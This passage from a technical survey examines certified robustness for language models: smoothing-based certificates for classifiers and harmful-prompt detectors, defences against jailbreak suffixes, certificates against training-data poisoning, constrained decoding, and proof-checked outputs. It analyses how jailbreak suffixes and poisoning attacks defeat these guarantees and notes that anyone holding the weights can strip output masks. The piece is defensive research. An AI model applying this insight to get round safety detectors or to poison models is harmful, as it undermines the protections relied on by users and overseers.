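By definition, $\gamma$ is the highest such probability over all possible edits, which nobody can measure. CluCERT uses the winner's vote share instead. This assumes that copies containing the edited words were no more likely than others to vote for the winner, but an attacker would pick the words that matter most.

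The system first uses a language model to cut the text down to its most important words. It then makes copies of the shortened text, hides some words at random in each, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning has changed too much, and uses ChatGPT-3.5 to label the rest. The table gives the average number of edited words for which the paper reports a certificate.

| Task | CluCERT | Hiding words without filling the gaps |
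|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| Topic of news items (AG News) | 3.51 | 2.78 |
| Final number of a school maths problem (GSM8K) | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The accuracy figures come from a different model, Vicuna, which correctly labelled 91.0% of SST-2 sentences and 84.3% of AG News items when not under attack.

These radii are better treated as estimates, and not only because of $\gamma$. The proof assumes that the original and the edited text produce the same copy whenever the edited word is hidden. But looking up synonyms in a dictionary requires the hidden word, so editing that word changes what fills the gap. An edit can also change which words are kept in the first step, while the radius counts only edits to the shortened text.

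### Safety detectors with a very low threshold

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors that flag harmful prompts. In one version, each token is hidden independently with probability $\beta$. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, all of them are hidden in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies. The share of flagged copies after the attack is therefore at least

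$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a single replacement can lower the share of flagged copies by 90 percentage points, so no certificate is possible if the detector flags a prompt only when a majority of its copies are flagged. Chen and colleagues lower the threshold to $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so the detector flags a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 copies is flagged. This allows a certificate for two replacements when $p_A$ is slightly above 0.99, and for three when it is slightly above 0.999.

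The threshold comes from a test on harmless prompts. If none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt is flagged, the true flagging rate for that prompt is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence.

On 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, and one based on Llama 3 8B had 1.54. Both figures are for a version that replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. A separate test fixed the start of each prompt and added padding at the end to simulate a suffix attack. In that test, the Llama detector's average radius was 6.41 token replacements after the fixed start. None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions.

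The results depend heavily on the low threshold. Across three detectors, the average radius fell from 1.63 at the original threshold to 0.79 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1. Each certificate required a million noisy copies of one prompt, and all the experiments together ran for about two weeks on eight GPUs.

The low threshold would also require a server to check many copies of each prompt. For an attacked prompt, the certificate guarantees only that slightly more than one copy in 22,000 is flagged. At that rate, the server would need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of at least one flag. The test on harmless prompts does not rule out that some have a rate just below the threshold, and their copies would be flagged almost as often.

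A certified radius can also be too large. If a detector has a certified radius of 1 on "how to make a bomb", it must also flag "how to make a cake". Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens one has to replace in each AdvBench request to remove its harmful meaning, and concluded that a detector should tolerate at most 2.12 replacements on average. One variant, in which GPT-4o fills in the hidden words before the detector runs, had an average radius of 2.76. By the same estimate, it provably flags some requests that are no longer harmful.

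### From labels to responses

Every system so far votes on a short answer, such as "harmful", "positive" or the number 42. A vote over whole responses rarely produces a winner, because a model words its answer differently for each altered copy of the prompt. If 100 copies lead to 100 different texts, each text gets 1% of the vote, which leaves no margin to certify.

An oracle can turn the responses back into labels. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model's response to a noisy copy passes the oracle's test. The bound $p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$ still applies, but it is far too weak. With $\beta = 0.25$ and two replaced tokens, it guarantees only that 6.25% of responses pass, even if every response to noisy copies of the original prompt passed. A low threshold made the bound useful for the detector because one flag in thousands of copies can be enough to block a prompt, but a user who wants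 safe responses needs nearly all of them to pass. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and certify the detector instead of the model's output.

Altered prompts also worsen responses. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 67.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, when given 70% of the tokens and 34.2% when given 10%.

### Assuming that attacks are fragile

Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks that append a strange string of characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and generates a response to every copy. A judge then decides which responses are jailbroken, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority.

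SmoothLLM gets a stronger guarantee by assuming that the attack's suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. A copy of the prompt then resists the attack if the random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the suffix, and the probability of that is easy to compute.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate of attacks fell steadily as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. The curve they fitted for one attack on Llama 2 levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. Let $X$ be the number of suffix characters that change in one copy. The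 probability that this copy resists is then

$$\alpha \ge (1 - \varepsilon) \Pr[X \ge k],$$

and the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t = \lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1 - \alpha)^{N - t}.$$

In the worked example, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the fitted curve gives $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. At least 6 changes land in the suffix with probability 0.978, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.929. With ten copies, the formula gives a success probability above 99.99%.

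That number is too optimistic, because the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is an average over many attacks, whereas the definition applies to each suffix separately. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive almost any change and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but ten copies are no better than one against the durable suffixes. The defence then fails 5% of the time rather than about once in 50,000 attempts, and an attacker has every reason to look for the durable suffixes.

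If small edits don't break an attack, the certificate neither guarantees protection nor implies that the attack will succeed. This matters most for jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences, which don't depend on exact spelling. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested one such attack and found that it survived more changes.

### Voting among separately trained models

Voting can also protect against data poisoning, where someone plants training examples to make a model misbehave. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide the fine-tuning data into separate parts and train one model on each. At every step, the models vote on the next token. Changing one training example affects only one model, so $k$ changes can alter at most $k$ votes. If the winning token leads the runner-up by at least $2k + 1$ votes, $k$ changes cannot replace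 it.

The chaining argument for greedy decoding extends this to longer text. The attacker's influence does not grow from step to step because the same $k$ models are compromised throughout.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability. It is a strict requirement for text, because most changes of wording are harmless. In their example, a safe cleaning tip begins with "You", and a dangerous one, which recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, begins with "To". Replacing "You" with "To" already violates stability, although the dangerous advice comes much later in the sentence. They therefore propose a weaker property, validity, which requires only that an attacker can't force a particular harmful output.

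Suppose 20 models cast 13 votes for "Sorry", 4 for "I" and 3 for "You". An attacker who controls five of the "Sorry" models can make "I" win by 9 votes to 8. Making "Sure" win takes seven models, for a result of 7 to 6, because it starts with no votes. The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm computes a lower bound on the number of models an attacker must control to make any target token win. It moves votes from the leading token to the target, then from the top two once they are tied, and continues in this way until the target wins.

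For a harmful phrase, the method tests each token assuming the models have already written the ones before it. The paper takes the smallest of the tokens' budgets as the budget for the phrase. This is sound but stricter than necessary, because the attacker has to force every token, so even the largest budget would be a valid bound.

Voting token by token is slow because the models have to wait for one another. A faster version lets each model write several tokens on its own before a vote on the whole phrase. But if 20 models give the same advice in ten wordings, with two votes each, no wording has a margin over the others.

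The table compares the two properties for 20 models based on OLMo-1B, a small open model, and trained on human preference data. The harmful target for each prompt is the dataset's unsafe response. The validity tests used a slightly lower sampling temperature.

| Changed examples | First token cannot change | Average stable length | First harmful token cannot be forced | Average length before the harmful text can be forced |
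|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 tokens | 100% | 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 tokens | 99.1% | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 tokens | 54.8% | 9.2 tokens |

Validity holds for much longer, but each certificate excludes only one exact string, not its paraphrases.

The method suits tool calls better because the list of possible outputs is short. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools, and counted every valid call other than the chosen one as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples, or 0.5%. However, the system picked the right tool only 67% of the time, and the certificate applies equally to wrong choices. Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per call, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

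The number of models also limits the guarantee. With 20 models, no stability certificate can cover more than nine changed examples, however large the dataset is. In a separate experiment, an attack poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any certificate covers. Its highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%. In the same setting, its success rate against the vote was 5.7%, so the vote evidently helps against that attack even without a guarantee.

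Ghitu and Wicker extend validity to conversations, where a user may ask "Are you sure?" and the attacker must maintain the harmful answer over several turns. They use an optimisation program to find the set of compromised models that would do the most damage over a batch of prompts. With nine changed examples, they report that the share of protected first tokens rises from 54.8% to 99.0%.

The 99% figure is doubtful. As printed, the optimisation problem lets the attacker influence only models that already vote for the harmful token, but an attack has to change the votes of the others. In the single-prompt results, seven changed examples already leave 17% of first tokens unprotected. An attacker who compromised nine models at random would succeed on most of those prompts at once, so the true share can hardly be that high.

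### Random prompts from a stated distribution

All the certificates so far start from one given prompt. Another way to cover many prompts is to draw some at random and compute a confidence interval. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) does this for social bias. The method takes a request, such as completing a sentence about a profession, and creates versions that differ only in the gender or race of the person. It puts the same random prefix in front of each version, and a bias detector compares the responses. The certificate bounds the probability that a random prefix leads to unbiased responses.

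The prefixes come from three distributions:

- random sequences of tokens
- a well-known jailbreak mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks, with a few tokens changed at random
- the same jailbreak with random noise added to its embeddings, which requires access to the model's weights

Each certificate uses 50 random prefixes and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table shows the average lower and upper bounds over 250 requests about professions.

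| Model | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Noisy embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.92–1.0 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.92–1.0 | 0.60–0.83 | not possible |
| GPT-4 | 0.92–1.0 | 0.80–0.96 | not possible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 | not possible |

With the original jailbreak in front of the request, 99.9% of GPT-4's results were unbiased. A fixed test using only that jailbreak would therefore have missed the failures that variations of it caused.

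With 50 samples, the best possible interval is 0.93 to 1.0, which still allows biased responses to up to 7% of prefixes. A refusal counts as unbiased. The detector for these requests agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases.

The guarantee and the interval that Wadhwa and colleagues compute over their sampled prompts also assume that prompts are drawn independently from the stated distribution. Real users don't begin their questions with random tokens or randomly mixed jailbreaks, so these probabilities don't apply to ordinary use. They also don't limit how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker can put one rare but effective prefix in front of every prompt.

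## Constrained generation and checked outputs

A developer can place a simple program between the model and the user instead of analysing the network. The program can remove every token that would break a required format as the model writes, or it can accept the finished output only if it comes with a valid proof that it is correct. Either guarantee holds for every prompt, including those an attacker picks, whatever the model's weights are.

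### Removing invalid tokens

Suppose a form needs a month in JSON, a common text format for data, and the only valid responses are those from `{"month":"01"}` through `{"month":"12"}`. An automaton can describe this format. It is a small machine that reads text one character at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in.

| Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | the fixed opening `{"month":"` |
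| `{"month":"` | 0 or 1 |
| `{"month":"0` | 1 to 9 |
| `{"month":"1` | 0, 1 or 2 |
| `{"month":"07` | the fixed closing `"}` |
| `{"month":"07"}` | only the end token |

A token can contain several characters, so at each step the program runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from its current state. Suppose that, at the first digit, the model gives "July" a probability of 0.60, "7" 0.20, "0" 0.10, "1" 0.06, and "12" and "13" 0.02 each. "July" and "7" fail at their first character and "13" at its second. The program sets these three probabilities to zero, which is called masking, and divides the others by their total of 0.18. "0" now has a probability of 0.56, "1" has 0.33 and "12" has 0.11.

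In general, a text $s$ is completable if some continuation of it passes the format's test $\Phi$, a definition from *ChopChop* (2025). For a prompt $x$, the masked model picks token $v$ with probability

$$q(v \mid x, s) = \frac{p(v \mid x, s)}{Z(x, s)} \ \text{ if } sv \text{ is completable, and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $Z(x, s)$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The mask allows the end token only if $s$ already passes $\Phi$.

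The empty text can be extended to a valid response, and every allowed token keeps this true, so any response the model finishes is valid. If $B$ is the set of finished responses that $\Phi$ rejects, then $P(B \mid x) = 0$ for every prompt $x$, under greedy decoding and sampling at any temperature.

*SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024), which presents a masking tool for JSON, SQL, Python and Go, calls a mask sound if it keeps every valid token and complete if it removes every invalid one. The guarantee above comes only from completeness in this sense, so the word "sound" can mislead here. The tool's fast implementation looks just one or two grammar symbols ahead, so it may keep a token that starts correctly and then breaks the grammar.

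### When the guarantee holds

The program has to check every character of each token in a vocabulary that may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports doing this on a laptop's graphics processor in 7 to 18 microseconds per step, while one run of the model takes 7 to 15 milliseconds. Masking can save time, because the program can write text that has only one valid form, such as the opening of the month field, without a separate run of the model. Such text made up 31% of the tokens in six data-extraction tasks.

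The mask must also block any token that leaves no valid way to finish the text. For example, if the program checks the first digit of the day in a month-day date without looking at the month, it allows "02-3", which no further digit can turn into a real date. For a grammar, a program can work out exactly which partial texts can be completed. No program can do this for every decidable test, because the search for a valid continuation may never end.

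Finally, the response needs enough room to finish. SynCode removed 96% of the syntax errors in Python and Go programs, and the remaining errors came from programs that reached the length limit before they were complete. The remedy is to compute $d(s)$, the smallest number of tokens that can complete $s$. With $K$ tokens left, the mask allows token $v$ only if

$$d(sv) \le K - 1.$$

Suppose a model is writing a list of single digits in which every character is one token. If the text so far is "[3" and two tokens remain, the mask removes the comma because a comma would require another digit and a bracket. The model then has to close the list. If a valid response fits within the token limit at the start, one still fits after every step. Under tight limits, Asadulaev's version of this rule produced 90 valid outputs out of 90, compared with 3 without it.

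*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for nested formats such as program code, where the automaton also needs a stack to track open brackets. The number of tokens needed to close an unfinished output depends on the format. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which studies translating sentences into formal notations of their meaning, it was at most 8 in one notation and 40 in another.

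### What masking does to the answers

Masking changes the relative probabilities of valid responses. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The format accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the original model gives every string the same probability. Each valid string should therefore have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so the masked model starts with 0 half the time. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so its probability is 1/2.

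The exact correction looks ahead. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from $s$, finishes with a valid response. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the right probability for the next token is

$$p(v \mid x, s) \cdot \frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}.$$

In the example, $h$ is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a 0, which gives $\frac12 \cdot \frac{1/16}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$. At the start of a response, $h$ is the probability that BEAVER bounds by searching thousands of branches. Computing $h$ for a real model is intractable, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it. Their correction made the distribution four to five times closer to the right one, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. A bad estimate cannot break the format, because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask already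 allows.

Another option is to let the model write freely and discard invalid responses. This preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to valid responses, but it may never produce one. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, a model trained on little data failed to produce a valid response in eight attempts for 10.2% of inputs.

Masking can also prevent a model from working out its answer. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no model restricted in this way can decide for graphs of every size whether a path connects two points, although a model that can write out intermediate steps can do so. CRANE therefore lets the model reason freely and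 applies the mask only between two markers around the answer.

The table shows results on maths problems whose answers are formulas. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of valid formulas.

| Model | Mask from the start | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, masked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% (99%) | 29% (82%) | 38% (94%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% (98%) | 30% (95%) | 33% (95%) |
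| QwQ-32B | 38% (91%) | 43% (87%) | 46% (88%) |

Letting the model reason first gives the most correct answers but weakens the guarantee, because the model has to write the opening marker itself and a response without that marker has no masked part.

In more recent experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from the prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking six open-weight models for a format such as JSON lowered their accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and that masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Masking could still lower accuracy sharply. GPT-5.4-nano's score on maths problems fell by 59.4 points when the mask enforced XML, compared with 2.7 when the prompt only asked for XML.

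Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, report that masking never hurts if the prompt and expected format stay the same. Their proof holds the reasoning fixed and assumes the mask allows the correct answer. Masking then divides that answer's probability by factors of at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. In the month example, the probability of "0" rose for the same reason.

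The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues also masked text in which the model was still reasoning, which the proof does not cover. Masking could also raise scores more in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, because they counted correct answers in a broken format as wrong, while Lee and colleagues gave credit for them.

### Outputs that come with a proof

A mask can guarantee that a month is valid, but not that it is the right month. For some outputs, a proof can establish correctness. The model writes an output, such as a program, and a proof that it meets a specification, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. The system may return nothing, but anything it returns meets the specification.

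*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GPU kernels, the short programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on graphics processors. AI agents now write many of these kernels. The specification is a reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The theorem is that, for every input and every initial machine state that holds it, the kernel finishes without a fault and returns the same result as the reference in exact arithmetic.

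The checker is Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. Before any kernel arrives, human experts define a model of the GPU and the meaning of each operation in Lean. A fixed translator then converts the kernel's text into a Lean definition, and the proof has three stages:

1. Lean checks that the kernel has no data race, which means that no thread writes to a memory location while another thread may be using it.
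2. An agent reorganises the kernel's instructions into loops and larger blocks, and proves that this version behaves identically.
3. Agents prove, block by block, that the reorganised version computes the same function as the reference.

If Lean rejects a proof, its error messages go back to the agent, which tries again. The theorem comes from fixed definitions, so the agent cannot replace it with an easier one.

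| Kernels | Model writing the proofs | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single operations, in PTX | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| The same 12 operations, in CUDA | GLM 5.3 | 9 |
| The same 12 operations, in HIP | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 combined operations, in PTX | Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| 10 kernels from public software | GLM 5.3 or Opus 5.5 | 9 |

PTX, CUDA and HIP are languages for programming GPUs. Every failure in the first four rows was a proof that ran out of attempts or budget, so an uncertified kernel may still be correct. GLM 5.3 read about 315 million tokens on average for each successful PTX proof in the first row. The researchers also introduced one error into each of 42 copies of verified kernels, and LARK rejected all 42.

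The rejected public kernel computes softmax in llm.c, a program for training language models. One of its threads reads a memory cell that another thread may be writing at the same time. The kernel then discards the value, so its result is still correct and testing its outputs could not reveal the race. LARK rejects even harmless races like this one because it accepts a kernel only if it can prove that no race exists.

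Zhang and colleagues made small changes to all ten kernels before verification. In nine of them, at least one change affected the meaning, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the certificates for those nine apply to the adapted versions, not the originals.

The proof still depends on trusting Lean, the model of the GPU, and the description of how the surrounding software launches the kernel. The researchers tested the meaning of each operation against real hardware on random inputs but did not prove it correct. An agent wrote the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and only tests support that version too. The theorem treats memory as unlimited, so it doesn't rule out writes outside the memory allocated to the kernel.

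The largest omission for language models is rounding error, which is ignored when arithmetic is assumed to be exact. Two kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can both be certified, even though the resulting rounding differences make a server's greedy responses change with batch size.

### Certificates for the steps around a model

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, extends proof checking to systems that retrieve documents, answer questions and take actions. He draws a trust boundary between the language model, which may be wrong, and the structured data derived from its output, about which Lean can prove facts. The three main kinds of certificate cover the following:

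- **Grounding:** the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents contradict stays below a threshold.
- **Paraphrase stability:** a listed set of rewordings moves a query's embedding by no more than a stated distance.
- **Agent actions:** each action meets stated conditions before and after it runs.

A grounding certificate can stop a medical answer in which most claims have support but one contradicts the drug's label. It does not prove that the answer is true. Other models split the answer into claims and judge whether each document supports or contradicts them, and the certificate assumes that these judgements are right.

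On a public set of questions, the grounding check caught every contradiction that Koomullil inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler similarity score could catch them all only by wrongly blocking 26.6%. He revised the test's hypotheses after earlier versions, so this result needs replication.

In a test with file operations, the action check blocked 67% of unsafe actions and no legitimate deletions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of unsafe actions. The action check missed the 95% target because the stated conditions did not cover the remaining attacks.

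### Omissions, removable checks and ordinary prose

The most serious objection to both approaches is that the specification may leave out something important, as it did for those missed attacks. This objection applies to every oracle. However, people can inspect and repair a specification. Koomullil's logs revealed the missing conditions, and someone reviewing the matrix multiplication kernel in LARK's main example can read a short reference program instead of about 300 lines of low-level code. But this helps only if somebody notices the omission, and if an action cannot be undone, a log of attacks that already succeeded may come too late.

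Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the check. A mask is a separate program that changes the network's scores, so a user who runs the model without it gets unrestricted output. The same applies to VALID's filter. For checked artefacts, the recipient can run the check. LARK exports each certificate as a project that anyone can verify in Lean without LARK, so a company can refuse kernels that arrive without one. Similarly, a server that controls a database can reject unsafe actions whichever model proposes them. None of this restrains a user who wants harmful text for their own use. A proof about the network itself would still hold without the mask, but the same user could retrain the weights, and the proof would not cover the retrained network.

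Masking offers the strongest guarantee of form available for tool calls, database queries and data records, because an invalid string has zero probability for every prompt. For programs and mathematical results with a precise specification, a checked proof also covers what the output does or states. Most prose has no such specification, and Koomullil excludes creative writing and open-ended generation from his design. A developer can still check the structured parts of a text, such as whether a dose lies within a listed range, but no grammar or theorem rules out wrong advice around that dose.
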